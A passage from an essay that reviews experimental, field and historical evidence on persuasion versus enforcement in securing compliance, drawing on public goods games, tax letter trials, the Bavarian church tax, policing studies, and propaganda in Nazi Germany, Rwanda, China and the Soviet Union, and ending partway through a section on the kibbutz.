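If each gives 12, both gain the same amount, 8, but the poorer player has given everything. If each gives half of their endowment, the sacrifice is proportionate, but the poorer player gets most of the benefit. Pairs with unequal endowments reached the threshold significantly less often than equal pairs. They did particularly badly in the early rounds, when many gave too little or wasted money by giving too much. In groups of four, where some players' contributions were also more productive than others', the problem lasted throughout the game.

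Inequality did less harm when every contribution earned a proportional return, with no threshold to reach. Groups gained the most in total when the richer player was also the more productive one. Both players then gave everything they had in 43.5% of rounds, compared with 18.3% when the richer player was the less productive one. Even unequal players can easily recognise "everyone gives all they can" as a standard, but when they have to reach a threshold, they are left to argue over how much each will give.

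Other evidence on inequality broadly agrees. Suchon and Théroude (2025) pooled 24 experiments in which returns were proportional, and found that inequality reduced contributions and that the rich gave a smaller share of their money than the poor. In *The Impact of Resource Inequality on Cooperative Behavior in Social Dilemmas*, groups in which some members had 40 units and others 20 contributed 55% of what they had, while groups in which everyone had 20 contributed 74%. The amounts contributed did not differ significantly, however, because the unequal groups had more to begin with. Jin and colleagues found no association between a game's symmetry and cooperation, perhaps because the effects of inequality cancel out when researchers average over games as different as those Wang and colleagues used.

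Unequal groups may also disagree about enforcement itself. In *Luck or merit?*, Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues (2025) let players vote on a costly central system for punishing free riders. Poorer players would have earned more under effective punishment whatever the source of the inequality, but they voted for it only when the inequality came from luck, not when richer players had earned their advantage. Arguments about who deserves what can therefore affect whether a group adopts enforcement, as well as whether it can manage without it.

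None of these games includes a player like the bar owner who loses from early closing even if every bar complies. The unequal players can always find an agreement that benefits all of them, or at least harms none. The experiments therefore show that talk can help people agree on how to divide a gain, which is easier than persuading someone to accept a loss.

### Outsiders

Agreements face a different danger when some users of a resource have not joined them. Suppose six of the eight players in the common-pool game agree to limit themselves to 4.5 tokens each, while the other two promise nothing and maximise their own earnings. The restraint of the six makes the pool more profitable, so each outsider raises their stake from 8 tokens to 15.

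| | Each insider's gain (cents) | Each outsider's gain (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody restrains themselves | 16 | 16 |
| Six restrain themselves | 17 | 56 |
| All eight restrain themselves | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The insiders have given up nearly half of their use of the pool and gained about one cent each. They haven't made a mistake or broken their word, and more discussion among the six wouldn't help much.

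Schmitt, Swope and Walker (2000) examined this problem in *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*. They let some users of a common pool talk but kept others out of the discussion. Communication was less effective than when everyone could take part. The outsiders took advantage of the insiders' restraint. Their presence also weakened the insiders' agreement, because an insider who had cheated could let the others blame the outsiders when too many tokens turned up in the pool. Honest insiders then could not tell whether their own agreement was holding, and conditional cooperators are likely to give up under that uncertainty.

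An agreement can also harm people who are left out of it. In one of the games that Alsobay and colleagues ran, 15 players used the chat window to organise a ring in which they spent all their coins on rewarding one another. Since each reward was worth more than it cost, they earned far more than they could have by contributing to the common pot, as the designers intended. The researchers dropped the game from their analysis. In this case only the research budget lost money, but firms that agree on prices gain at their customers' expense, and they too may keep their word to one another. Because talk helps the people who take part in it, it may weaken a rule meant to protect others.

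### Why talk works

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom emphasised that cheap talk (communication that costs nothing and binds nobody) leads players to overharvest less and earn more, contrary to what game theory predicts.

He, Offerman and van de Ven (2017), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, separated several possible reasons why people cooperate more after meeting. Pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person social dilemma, once. Meeting might make a player care more about the other person, help the player judge whether the other is likely to cooperate and act accordingly, or lead the player to make a promise and then feel bound by it. Promises were important, but most of the increase in cooperation came from players recognising cooperative partners.

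The game ended after one choice, so fear of what a partner would do next time can't explain why people cooperated. That makes it some of the cleanest evidence that talk can change behaviour without enforcement, although it covers one decision rather than years of temptation. It also suggests that the larger effects of face-to-face talk are less encouraging for someone who wants to persuade an unwilling group, because much of the effect comes from revealing goodwill that people already have. A conditional cooperator who meets another one learns that cooperating is safe, but a free rider who meets a conditional cooperator learns that there is somebody to exploit, and may promise anything to get them to cooperate.

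*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reaches a similar conclusion about a game of climate investment. Letting players tell one another how they felt and how they expected things to go improved results, even in culturally mixed groups. Cooperative players who could communicate kept investing when their group had fallen behind, instead of giving up. Communication did not change the behaviour of genuine free riders. This evidence suggests that climate negotiators might do better to draw on existing goodwill than to persuade sceptics.

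Recognizing an untrustworthy player helps less in a larger group. In a two-person game, someone who distrusts a partner can refuse to cooperate with that partner alone. In a public goods game with ten players, someone who spots one free rider can respond only by giving less to everybody. A discussion that exposes a free rider could therefore do more harm than no discussion, unless the group can punish or exclude that person.

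### Large groups, one-way messages and parties who never meet

Surprisingly, Balliet found that communication had a stronger effect in larger groups than in smaller ones, perhaps because it is harder to guess what nine strangers will do than what one will. But even the larger laboratory groups are small enough to hold a single conversation. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, no group had more than 20 members. A trade with 5,000 firms cannot hold one conversation, and if it holds 500 small ones, each will produce trust among ten firms that know nothing about the other 4,990.

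Most organised persuasion is also one-way. A minister who addresses the country on television can explain the rule and perhaps make one outcome a focal point, but viewers cannot make promises in return or learn whether they can rely on their neighbours. In the pooled results, written messages had less than half the effect of meeting face to face, even though players in such experiments can often reply to each other. A broadcast or a leaflet, which nobody can answer, would probably have even less effect.

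Large groups usually meet through representatives, who make promises that other people have to keep. In the laboratory, the player who tells seven others face to face "four and a half tokens each" then makes the choice personally. When the head of a fishers' association gives the same assurance to a rival fleet, he or she would feel the guilt if it were broken, but may not have a boat. The skippers never spoke to the other side, so they made no promise and had no chance to judge anyone's character. The agreement can therefore fail at sea even if the negotiators trust each other completely and with good reason. States face a version of this problem whenever the official who signs a treaty has to rely on others to carry it out.

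The players in Magdeburg never met each other either. They sat anonymously at separate computers and exchanged only numbers. In ordinary public goods games, announcing numbers without words adds almost nothing to cooperation, yet these players' pledges seem to have helped. Part of the reason must be that they shared a target and feared the same disaster, so a player who believed the others' pledges often had a selfish reason to contribute. After every round, they also saw exactly what each player had given. On average, each group of six pledged a total of roughly €30 for the last three rounds and then gave within a euro of that amount. Skippers in a fishing fleet could also pledge to stop discarding fish, but nobody could check their pledges against the catch.

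## Field experiments: appeals and threats to taxpayers and citizens

Taxes offer the best test of persuasion against enforcement outside the laboratory. Taxpayers' interests conflict because each gains when others pay more. Almost everyone has to decide how honestly to report, as *Voluntary Tax Compliance* points out, and can evade a little or a lot. Tax authorities already write to thousands of people, so they can appeal to the consciences of some, chosen at random, and threaten others with an audit, then look up what each group paid.

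Most of these experiments compare appeals with threats, not with actual enforcement. A threatening letter may change how likely people think an audit is, but the experiments rarely add auditors, and real audits may increase compliance more than the threat of them. The appeals also come from authorities that can punish, so people who respond to an appeal may be influenced by the possibility of an audit.

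### Letters in Minnesota and Lima

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to about 20,000 taxpayers explaining what their taxes funded, including the 30% or more of state taxes that supported education, and saying that the whole community suffers when people do not pay what they owe. It told another 20,000 that many Minnesotans wrongly believed cheating was routine, and that people who file returns pay 93% of the income tax they owe voluntarily. A control group of 20,000 received neither letter. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001), in *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?*, compared how each group's reported income and taxes changed from the year before. They found little evidence that either letter had an overall effect, though some groups of taxpayers seemed to respond.

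The department's project director read the results more favourably. In *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*, Coleman (1996) reported a modest increase in income and taxes among people who received the letter about cheating. The department tested that letter again a year later, with about 8,500 people in each group. In a follow-up with the same title, Coleman (2007) found that the median change in state tax was $86 among people who got the letter and $71 among those who did not, a gain of $15 for a letter that cost about $1 to send. A second letter to people who had already received the first made no difference.

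The disagreement is probably about statistics more than facts. A few people's incomes rise or fall enormously from one year to the next, and in the first experiment the standard deviation of the change was about $79,000. With 17,000 people in each group, the averages could easily differ by $1,500 by chance, which would hide an effect of $200. Coleman compared ranks and medians, which extreme incomes hardly affect.

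So the letter probably had a small effect, but conscience may not explain it. The control group received no letter, and the department had cited federal tax audits as evidence that most people pay. Coleman concedes that some recipients may have taken an appeal as a hint that an audit was coming.

The department also sent 1,724 people a warning that it would closely examine their next returns. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), Blumenthal and colleagues found that people on low and middle incomes then reported more, especially if their kind of income was easy to hide. People on high incomes reported less. The economists suggest that the wealthy treat an audit as a negotiation and so open with a low figure.

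The economist Lucia Del Carpio tested letters about a property tax in Lima. Ten days before the tax was due, two municipalities wrote to randomly chosen residents. Some received only a reminder, while others learned how many residents paid, how much the municipality enforced the tax, or both. Del Carpio reports in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that the reminder raised compliance by 10%. Compliance rose by 20% among residents who were told, truthfully, that a large majority paid voluntarily. Information about enforcement raised compliance no more than the reminder did.

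This is one of the better results for persuasion, but some of the extra payments could have come from fear of enforcement. Del Carpio surveyed residents before and after, and those who learned that their neighbours paid also came to believe that the municipality enforced the tax more. They may have reasoned that so many people would not pay unless somebody made them.

Between 60% and 70% of residents already paid, and residents had underestimated compliance by as much as 30%, so the municipalities also had good news to report. Del Carpio warns that where few people comply, telling everyone so could lower compliance further. An authority introducing a new rule has no record of compliance to report, so it cannot use this appeal when it most needs to persuade people.

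One explanation for weaker results in the United States, from a World Bank blog, is that Americans may already know that most people pay. But in a 1993 survey that Coleman cites, 27% of Minnesotans thought that more than half of taxpayers hid at least $500 of income. Minnesotans may instead have doubted what the tax department told them.

### Averaging the letters

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) pools 270 estimates from 53 papers on letters, digital messages and visits to taxpayers. It measures how many people complied rather than how much they paid, because amounts are hard to compare between taxes.

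| What taxpayers received | Share who complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| A reminder | 27.7% |
| A reminder and an appeal | 29.1% |
| A reminder and a threat | 30.9% |

The starting share is low partly because more than half of the estimates concern people who had already missed a deadline. Out of every 1,000 taxpayers, 14 more comply when an appeal is added to a reminder, and 32 more comply when a threat is added. About 700 fail to comply whichever letter they receive.

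Appeals that mentioned public services, other people's honesty or moral duty worked about equally well. Effects were weaker more than two months after the message, which suggests that an appeal may not sustain compliance. Visits in person worked better than letters. Talking face to face also worked better than written messages in the laboratory, but a visit from an official may be more frightening as well as more persuasive. The true effects may be smaller than these averages, since Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers selectively report favourable results.

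Threats raised compliance more than twice as much as appeals did, but that doesn't prove that people care more about penalties than about right and wrong. As Antinyan and Asatryan point out, a tax office may be better at changing what people believe about audits. It can tell a taxpayer the chance of an audit in one sentence, but changing what that person thinks about the state could take years of schooling or campaigning.

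Dong, Satyadini and Sinning (2025) found in *Location Matters* that threatening letters to small firms brought in about $30 over a year for every dollar spent, but backfired among already compliant firms near metropolitan tax offices.

### A tax that nobody enforced

Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016), in *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, studied a tax that was compulsory by law but had never been enforced. Protestants in part of Bavaria owe a local church tax of €5 to €100 a year, depending on income. Each May the church asks members to work out what they owe and transfer it. The church had never checked their figures against income tax records, although it could have done so and exposed every evader. The researchers linked the two sets of records and could see what each of 35,603 people owed and paid.

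Among members who received the church's usual letter in 2012, 21% paid at least the full amount. The other 79% paid less than they owed, and 92% of those paid nothing. Fewer than 9% of eligible members in these parishes attended services, according to *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run field trials. Many who paid in full were therefore probably not churchgoers.

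For that fifth of members, the church tax comes close to meeting all three conditions for compliance without enforcement. They gave up money and faced no penalty for keeping it. They also kept paying over several years. Members who paid in full in 2011 had done so, on average, in about two of the previous three years. When the church told one group that it did not verify anyone's income, earlier evaders paid slightly less, but earlier full payers kept paying much as before, so they had not been paying out of a mistaken fear of audits.

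Dwenger and colleagues think many of the members who paid did so from a sense of duty to obey the law. Payments clustered at exactly the amount each person owed, and a member who gave only out of generosity would have no reason to choose €45 over €40 or €50. But the official amount may also have been a convenient figure for people who wanted to give something. Nearly half of those who met the full obligation paid more than they owed, so generosity clearly mattered too.

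Letters meant to persuade did little to make evaders pay. The researchers had the church tell one group that the tax supported their own parish, which it named, and tell another that people who paid gave €31 on average. There were weak signs that people who already overpaid gave more after these messages. Dwenger and colleagues note that people form their views of public services over a lifetime, so one sentence is unlikely to change them. If anyone had persuaded the fifth who were willing to pay, it was probably a parent, teacher or pastor, long before the experiment.

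The researchers also tested deterrence by having the church tell some members that it would verify the income of 10%, 20% or 50% of them. Evaders who received these warnings were almost 30% more likely to increase their payments than evaders who learned that there would be no checks. But the average share of the tax that warned evaders left unpaid fell by only about 3%, and a higher stated chance of a check made no clear difference.

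A more specific warning worked better. The church told another group that it would check half of the people who paid €10 or less and nobody who paid more. Many then paid just over €10, so the threat changed behaviour mainly around that threshold. These threats were still mild. The church carried out checks but fined nobody, and the experiment cannot show what would have happened if the church had compared every payment with the tax records and pursued every debt.

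Deterrence did not discourage members who already paid in full, so this result did not support Scott and Stephan's concern that penalties crowd out willingness. Rewards were less reliable. When the church offered payers a chance of a cash prize or public thanks in a newspaper, previous evaders became less likely to increase their payments, while people who had overpaid became more generous. The researchers suggest that rewards made the tax look voluntary, which pleased donors and gave evaders an excuse.

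Some evaders may just not have been paying attention. J-PAL reports that a shorter letter, with the amounts, the deadline and the legal duty on the first page, increased evaders' payments by 43%, though from a very low starting point. A regulator might therefore gain more from explaining a rule clearly than from arguing that people should obey it.

The 21% figure is not a reliable guide to how many people would obey other unenforced rules. The sums were small, and members could escape the tax by leaving the church. About 1% left each year, so some of those who most resented the tax may already have gone. But many of the remaining members rarely used the church, and might have felt more obliged to pay for hospitals or roads. The share who obeyed was still far below the 70% who waited at the red light in the laboratory, where much less money was at stake.

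### Unwilling or unable to cheat

If only a fifth of people pay a tax that nobody checks, it is puzzling that so many pay income tax when audits are rare. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that people may be willing to pay, may overestimate the chance of an audit, or may have little opportunity to cheat because employers and banks have already reported their income.

Henrik Kleven had examined the last of these with another group of economists in Denmark. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), they selected more than 40,000 taxpayers at random, and the tax authority thoroughly audited half of them. The auditors found that people had evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had reported, but on around 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. The following year, threats of an audit led people to report more of the income that only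 they reported, but had no effect on income that third parties also reported.

A country's taxpayers can therefore look much more honest than they are. Suppose employers and banks report 95 of every 100 kroner earned to the tax authority, and people hide 40% of the other five. Taxpayers then declare 98% of their income, but only 60% of the income they could easily hide.

Minnesota's 93% figure needs the same caution because it includes wages that employers had reported. The compliance of the Australian wage earners in Levi's account needs it too. Third-party reporting is a form of detection, like a camera on every deck, and can keep people honest even if nobody is ever fined.

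Danes still declared about 60% of the income that only they reported, although auditors probably missed some of what they hid, so inability to cheat does not explain all of their compliance. Conscience may explain part of the rest, but so may fear of audits and fines. The Bavarian church removed that fear, and most members paid nothing, but the two taxes differ too much for a comparison of the results to show how much conscience contributes. Religious commitment doesn't seem to explain the Danes' compliance either. Dwenger and colleagues note that Danish church members were no more compliant than other people once Kleven's group had allowed for third-party reporting.

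### Fair treatment and legitimacy

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that fair procedures lead people to see an authority as legitimate, and that this belief leads them to obey. Fair procedures, often called procedural justice, include listening to people, applying rules neutrally and showing respect. Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and this belief predicted reported lawbreaking better than fear of punishment did.

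If Tyler is right, a town council might get bar owners to obey an early closing time by hearing their objections and applying the rule to every bar alike.

Later surveys have found similar patterns. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* describes close links between fair treatment, perceived legitimacy and compliance. But a survey cannot easily show which of these causes the others. Someone raised to respect the law may think well of the police, speak politely to officers, receive politeness in return and commit few crimes. Fair treatment and obedience would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

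Randomised trials can separate these possibilities. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle, Tyler and colleagues studied 60 roadside operations in which police tested drivers' breath for alcohol. In half of them, officers followed a script that explained the purpose of the test, invited drivers' views and thanked them. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. However, only about one driver in eight returned the questionnaire, and the researchers did not measure whether drivers later drove drunk. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar trial in Scotland, where drivers who received the new treatment were less satisfied than those who received the old one.

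In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as legitimate and to obey the law. But they found little evidence that changing how officers behave changes how well citizens comply, and they thought the usual surveys could not settle whether it does. Tyler replied in *Procedural Justice and Policing* (2017) that researchers should judge the evidence as a whole, including experiments and studies outside policing, and that it was strong enough to guide reform. His reply makes the theory more plausible, but it does not supply the evidence that Nagin and Telep found lacking, because an employee who accepts a fair manager's decision is in a different position from a citizen deciding whether to break the law.

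A later trial, reported by David Weisburd, Telep and colleagues in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), came closer to filling this gap. The researchers randomly assigned 120 high-crime places in three American cities to officers with 40 hours of training in procedural justice or to officers without it. The trained officers made over 60% fewer arrests, and recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the other places. Residents were also less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force.

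Yet the researchers found no significant difference in residents' views of police legitimacy. So fair treatment may reduce crime, but perhaps not for the reason Tyler gives. The survey covered residents in general, so it could have missed a change in views among the smaller number of people officers stopped.

Minnesota's tax department tried a gentler approach, offering 3,448 taxpayers extra help with their forms by phone, partly in the hope that a better relationship would make them less inclined to evade. Only 14% called, and Coleman found no net effect on the income they reported or the tax they paid. This is weak evidence against Tyler, since a telephone line is only one part of fair treatment and most people never used it.

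Police officers and tax officials can still punish people, however courteous they are. A driver who refuses a breath test faces arrest even if the officer has read the whole script. These trials can show whether courtesy makes enforcement work better, but none tested a police force that had given up the power to arrest.

### Taxpayers who act together

Most people who received these letters decided alone how to respond. No association negotiated for Lima's homeowners, and no rival authority urged them to refuse. Businesses are somewhat more like organised groups, and 65 of the 270 estimates in the pooled study concern them. Antinyan and Asatryan found no robust difference between businesses and individuals. But *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* describes a trial by Barak Ariel in which neither moral arguments nor threats of penalties significantly improved companies' tax reporting.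 Each company in that trial was still answering for its own tax return rather than defending the interests of an industry.

In 1989 and 1990, the British government replaced a local tax based on property values with the poll tax, a flat charge on most adults, so a cleaner could owe as much as a millionaire in the same town. Opponents formed local anti-poll-tax unions and campaigned for people not to pay. Timothy Besley, Anders Jensen and Torsten Persson, whose research Dwenger and colleagues cite, found that evasion jumped. Compliance with local property taxes suffered for years after the government abolished the poll tax. Councils took large numbers of non-payers to court, so people were resisting threats as well as appeals. The campaigners had also persuaded people, and they reassured those who refused to pay that their neighbours were refusing with them.

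## Historical studies of propaganda and shared ideology

The letters in the tax experiments took a minute or two to read, and Dwenger and colleagues doubted that one sentence could change views formed over a lifetime. A government that runs the radio and the schools can repeat its message for years and silence anyone who disputes it, so persuasion is most likely to work in such campaigns. Their effects are hard to measure, though, because they usually reach the whole country and leave no comparison group. Economists have therefore studied cases where chance circumstances, such as a hill between a village and a transmitter, kept a message from some people but not from others.

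### German radio before and after 1933

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues compared parts of Germany with strong and weak radio signals. From 1929, the democratic Weimar government broadcast political news that favoured it, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive the broadcasts. Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933 and took control of the radio. In the election five weeks later, radio helped the Nazis. Since the effect reversed when the message did, it probably came from what people heard rather than from a lasting difference between places with good and poor reception.

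The Nazis' national vote share rose from 33% in November 1932 to 44% in March 1933. Radio can explain only part of this rise, because stormtroopers were also beating up the party's opponents.

Adena and colleagues then looked at antisemitic propaganda under the dictatorship. They used historical records to identify places with a long history of antisemitism, such as towns that had massacred Jews during the Black Death. Radio led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in those places, but fewer to do so where antisemitism had been weak.

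So the broadcasts mostly stirred up people who already agreed with them, and put off some who did not. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, collects similar results from other countries. In Indonesia, for example, elite campaigns against the Chinese minority led to riots only where local conditions made people receptive to the rhetoric. These results are discouraging for attempts to persuade groups with conflicting interests to keep a common rule, because the group that most needs persuading is usually the one that disagrees at the start.

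Denouncing a neighbour was also easy, and it might settle a quarrel or free up a flat. Denunciations gave the Gestapo, the secret police, information that its officers could not have gathered alone. In this case, propaganda led people to help with enforcement.

### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a campaign of extermination that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, as well as many Hutus who opposed it. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them.

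In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how many people the radio station RTLM led to take part in the violence in Rwanda. The country is so hilly that one village might receive RTLM clearly while another nearby received nothing. Yanagizawa-Drott used terrain maps to predict reception in 1,065 villages, and compared it with the number of people from each village whom local courts later prosecuted for violence. He compared villages within the same district and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitters. Villages with complete coverage had 62 to 69% more participants than villages with none. Few villages had close to complete coverage, so the effect on the whole country was much smaller.

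| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Share attributed to RTLM |
|---|---|---|
| By militias | 77,000 | 29% |
| By other individuals | 433,000 | 6.5% |
| All | 510,000 | 10% |

Reception of the state station, Radio Rwanda, which broadcast much less extreme material, had no such effect. Militia violence also rose in villages that could not receive RTLM but were within ten kilometres of people who could. These spillovers account for about 16,000 of the 22,000 militia members whom Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to the station.

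In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus had earlier challenged the popular view that radio drove the genocide. RTLM probably did not reach large areas where killing took place. Most of the killing was over by early May, but the most virulent surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. When he asked whether radio had led them to take part, 85% of those who answered said no, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men approached them in person. Prisoners may lie about their motives, but one who wanted an excuse could easily have blamed the radio.

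These findings conflict less than they seem to. Straus accepts that radio had a marginal but real effect and spurred on some of the most violent men, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 90% of participation to other causes. A farmer who joined because armed men came to his door would truthfully deny that radio had influenced him, even if a broadcast had prompted the men to come. The spillovers suggest that this happened often.

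Danning doubts the 10% estimate because it relies on where people could receive RTLM, not on who listened. The 1991 census found radios in 34% of households, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of people had reception. Rwandans may have carried radios up to their fields on the hillsides or gathered where the signal was good. One militia member listened from the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard. Random errors of this sort would usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so they do not account for the result. A more serious problem is that adding radio reception to the statistical model did not help it predict participation in villages outside the data used to fit it. A real but modest effect could be hard to detect among the many other causes of violence, but the 10% estimate is less certain than its precision suggests.

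Even if the estimate is right, it may not measure persuasion. RTLM made clear that the authorities would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property. It also spread the message "kill or be killed", which Yanagizawa-Drott points out was also a threat to Hutus who refused to join in. The threat was credible because soldiers and militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A listener could therefore have learned that looting was now safe and refusing was dangerous without coming to hate anyone. Broadcasts that dehumanised Tutsis may have changed people's values too, but the village data cannot separate the two effects.

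The data also cannot show what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime. Straus thinks the broadcasts mattered only in the context of a civil war and a state that could mobilise every village. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a post on a political science site, notes that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate cannot disprove this, since every village it covers was living through the same war.

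### China's new textbooks

Schools have years to teach an ideology, and pupils have to learn it for exams. Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced a new high-school curriculum that the government had designed partly to shape students' political views. Because the provinces switched in different years, some students studied the new textbooks while others of the same age elsewhere still used the old ones. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and used the staggered timing to separate the effect of the textbooks from differences between provinces and between year groups.

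Students who had used the new textbooks had a more favourable view of how China is governed. Their views on democracy had changed, and they were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. This is good evidence that a state can change beliefs, even among some of the country's ablest students, who might have been expected to see through the attempt. But Cantoni and colleagues describe the evidence on behaviour as mixed, and students who have learned to distrust free markets may still look for the best-paid jobs.

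### Changing minds and imposing costs

None of these campaigns asked its audience to keep making a sacrifice. German voters could switch parties, and students in Beijing could tick a different box, without losing anything. Many of the killers in Rwanda profited. One told an interviewer that the work had been more productive than raising crops and that tax collectors had ignored them.

Inciting one group against another is easier than persuading a group to restrain itself, because the people being incited don't bear the burden. For example, a town council might convince residents that late-night bars are a menace, and the residents would vote to close them at eleven. The campaign would have changed many residents' minds without making any bar owner more willing to close on time. It might even make the owners less likely to comply, if they concluded that the town despised them.

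Wartime Italy comes closer to a test, because people could be shot for helping the resistance to the German occupation. In *War of the Waves* (2020), Stefano Gagliarducci and colleagues used monthly variation in how much sunspots disrupted BBC broadcasts. Resistance activity increased when reception was good. They concluded, however, that the BBC had no lasting effect on the population's willingness to resist. It had helped existing partisans coordinate, and these partisans, like the laboratory players who recognised one another as cooperators, were already willing.

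### Propaganda as a show of strength

Chinese state television's main evening news programme, *Xinwen Lianbo*, is so stiff that viewers regularly make fun of it. Other programmes on the same network are livelier, but the government has kept the style for years despite many calls for reform, which is odd for a government that wants to persuade people.

The political scientist Haifeng Huang (2015) suggests that such propaganda works by signalling the government's strength. Only a powerful state could make a whole country sit through messages that hardly anyone finds convincing, so citizens infer that it could also deal with anyone who caused trouble. In the formula m + pF, the programme does not change conscience (m) but raises people's estimate of the chance (p) that the state will catch and punish them.

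Huang tested the idea on Chinese college students, who have to take courses in ideological and political education. Students with more exposure to these courses were no more satisfied with China's system of government, but they were more likely to think the regime strong and less willing to take part in political dissent. If the courses had worked by persuasion, satisfaction should have risen. The evidence is a correlation, so cautious students may have attended more classes. The result also appears to conflict with the textbook study, in which opinions of the government improved. But a well-written textbook and a dreary compulsory course could easily have different effects, and a state can use both.

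Huang (2018) returns to the point that a state may deter dissent by showing that it can impose unpersuasive messages on society. Lisa Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) describes an extreme case. Syrians under Hafez al-Assad had to hail him as the country's "premier pharmacist", among other absurdities. Hardly anyone believed it, and Wedeen argues that this was part of its power, because by repeating an obvious falsehood in public, Syrians showed one another how obedient everybody was.

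Propaganda of this kind is a form of threat, like the tax office's letter warning of an audit, though a broadcast costs less than a policeman on every corner. It is also another reason, besides those Scott gives, not to infer belief from public obedience, since people who obey after years of propaganda may have been convinced or intimidated. To tell which, a researcher has to ask whether people think better of the government, fear it more, or both.

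### Soviet labour discipline

In the 1930s, the Soviet state controlled every newspaper, school and trade union, and told workers that the factories now belonged to them. It needed workers to turn up on time, work hard and stay in their jobs. In August 1935, a miner called Alexei Stakhanov cut 102 tonnes of coal in a single shift, 14 times his quota, with helpers propping up the roof behind him. The Communist Party made him a national hero and urged every worker to follow his example.

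The Soviet Stakhanovite campaign, which praised workers for breaking production records, combined persuasion with material rewards. Lewis Siegelbaum's history, *Stakhanovism and the Politics of Productivity* (1988), describes the higher earnings, better flats and scarce goods that record-breakers received. In 1936 the government raised quotas across much of industry, so other workers had to produce more for the same pay. Some of them insulted or attacked the record-breakers, whose praised achievements had left other workers worse off.

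On 26 June 1940, with war spreading in Europe, the Soviet government lengthened the working day from seven hours to eight and made breaches of labour discipline a crime. Anyone who quit a job without permission faced two to four months in prison. Anyone who missed work or arrived more than 20 minutes late faced up to six months of "corrective labour", which usually meant staying in the same job and losing up to a quarter of their wages. Courts convicted about two million people in the second half of 1940, roughly one for every 15 state employees.

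Milder penalties had already failed. From the end of 1938, managers had to dismiss workers who were late without a good reason, but labour was so scarce that a dismissed worker could often find another job within days. Some who wanted to leave could come late on purpose. Peter Solomon recounts in *Soviet Criminal Justice under Stalin* (1996) that the new decree also met resistance from the people who had to apply it. Managers who were short of workers did not want to report offenders, and many judges passed light sentences until the leadership put pressure on them. Hume had argued that a ruler must at least win over his enforcers by opinion, but Stalin's government threatened them with prosecution too.

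The decree shows how little the leadership was willing to rely on belief. It had monopolised public argument for more than a decade and had secret police reports on what workers were saying, yet it still concluded that it needed the courts to get people to work on time. Some workers were sincere, though. Stephen Kotkin's study of the steel city of Magnitogorsk, *Magnetic Mountain* (1995), describes workers who learned to "speak Bolshevik", using official language about themselves and their work. Many found this useful, and often the same person was probably both sincere and self-interested. A committed worker might also have welcomed the punishment of colleagues who overslept, just as Levi's willing taxpayers want the government to pursue cheats.

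The offence was common, so the criminal penalties were not just an impatient wartime government's reaction to a few cases, and they stayed on the books until 1956. The heroic campaigns continued alongside them. If propaganda could have produced the same punctuality more cheaply, a poor country with overloaded courts would have had good reason to use it instead.

### The kibbutz

Soviet workers could not leave and had never agreed to the rules. Ideology has a much better record in communities whose members chose to join and were free to go. The most successful large-scale example was the kibbutz, an Israeli collective settlement. Members owned the property in common and received roughly equal shares of the income, whether they managed the factory or washed the dishes. The first kibbutz dates from 1910, and most kibbutzim shared equally until the 1990s. By then there were about 270 of them,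 with more than 100,000 residents.

An economist would expect a kibbutz that shares income equally to fail quickly. A member who works harder gets almost none of the extra output, so everyone has a reason to slack off. People who could earn more elsewhere have a reason to leave, and those who would earn less have a reason to apply. Ran Abramitzky examined how well these predictions held in *The Limits of Equality* (2008) and *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018).

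Slacking on the kibbutzim was a smaller problem than one would expect from theory. The founders were young socialists and Zionists who had come to build a new society, and they believed in it enough to find the work worthwhile in itself. Members also lived close together and ate in one dining hall, so everyone knew who had missed work, and gossip replaced much of the supervision a foreman would have provided.

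Leaving was a bigger problem. Abramitzky linked census records from 1983 and 1995 and found that educated and skilled members were more likely than others to leave. People who moved from the city to a kibbutz were disproportionately low earners. Kibbutzim tried to limit this by screening applicants, who usually had to live there on trial before the members voted on them. Members who left gave up their share of the common property, so rich kibbutzim could keep skilled members more easily than poor ones could.

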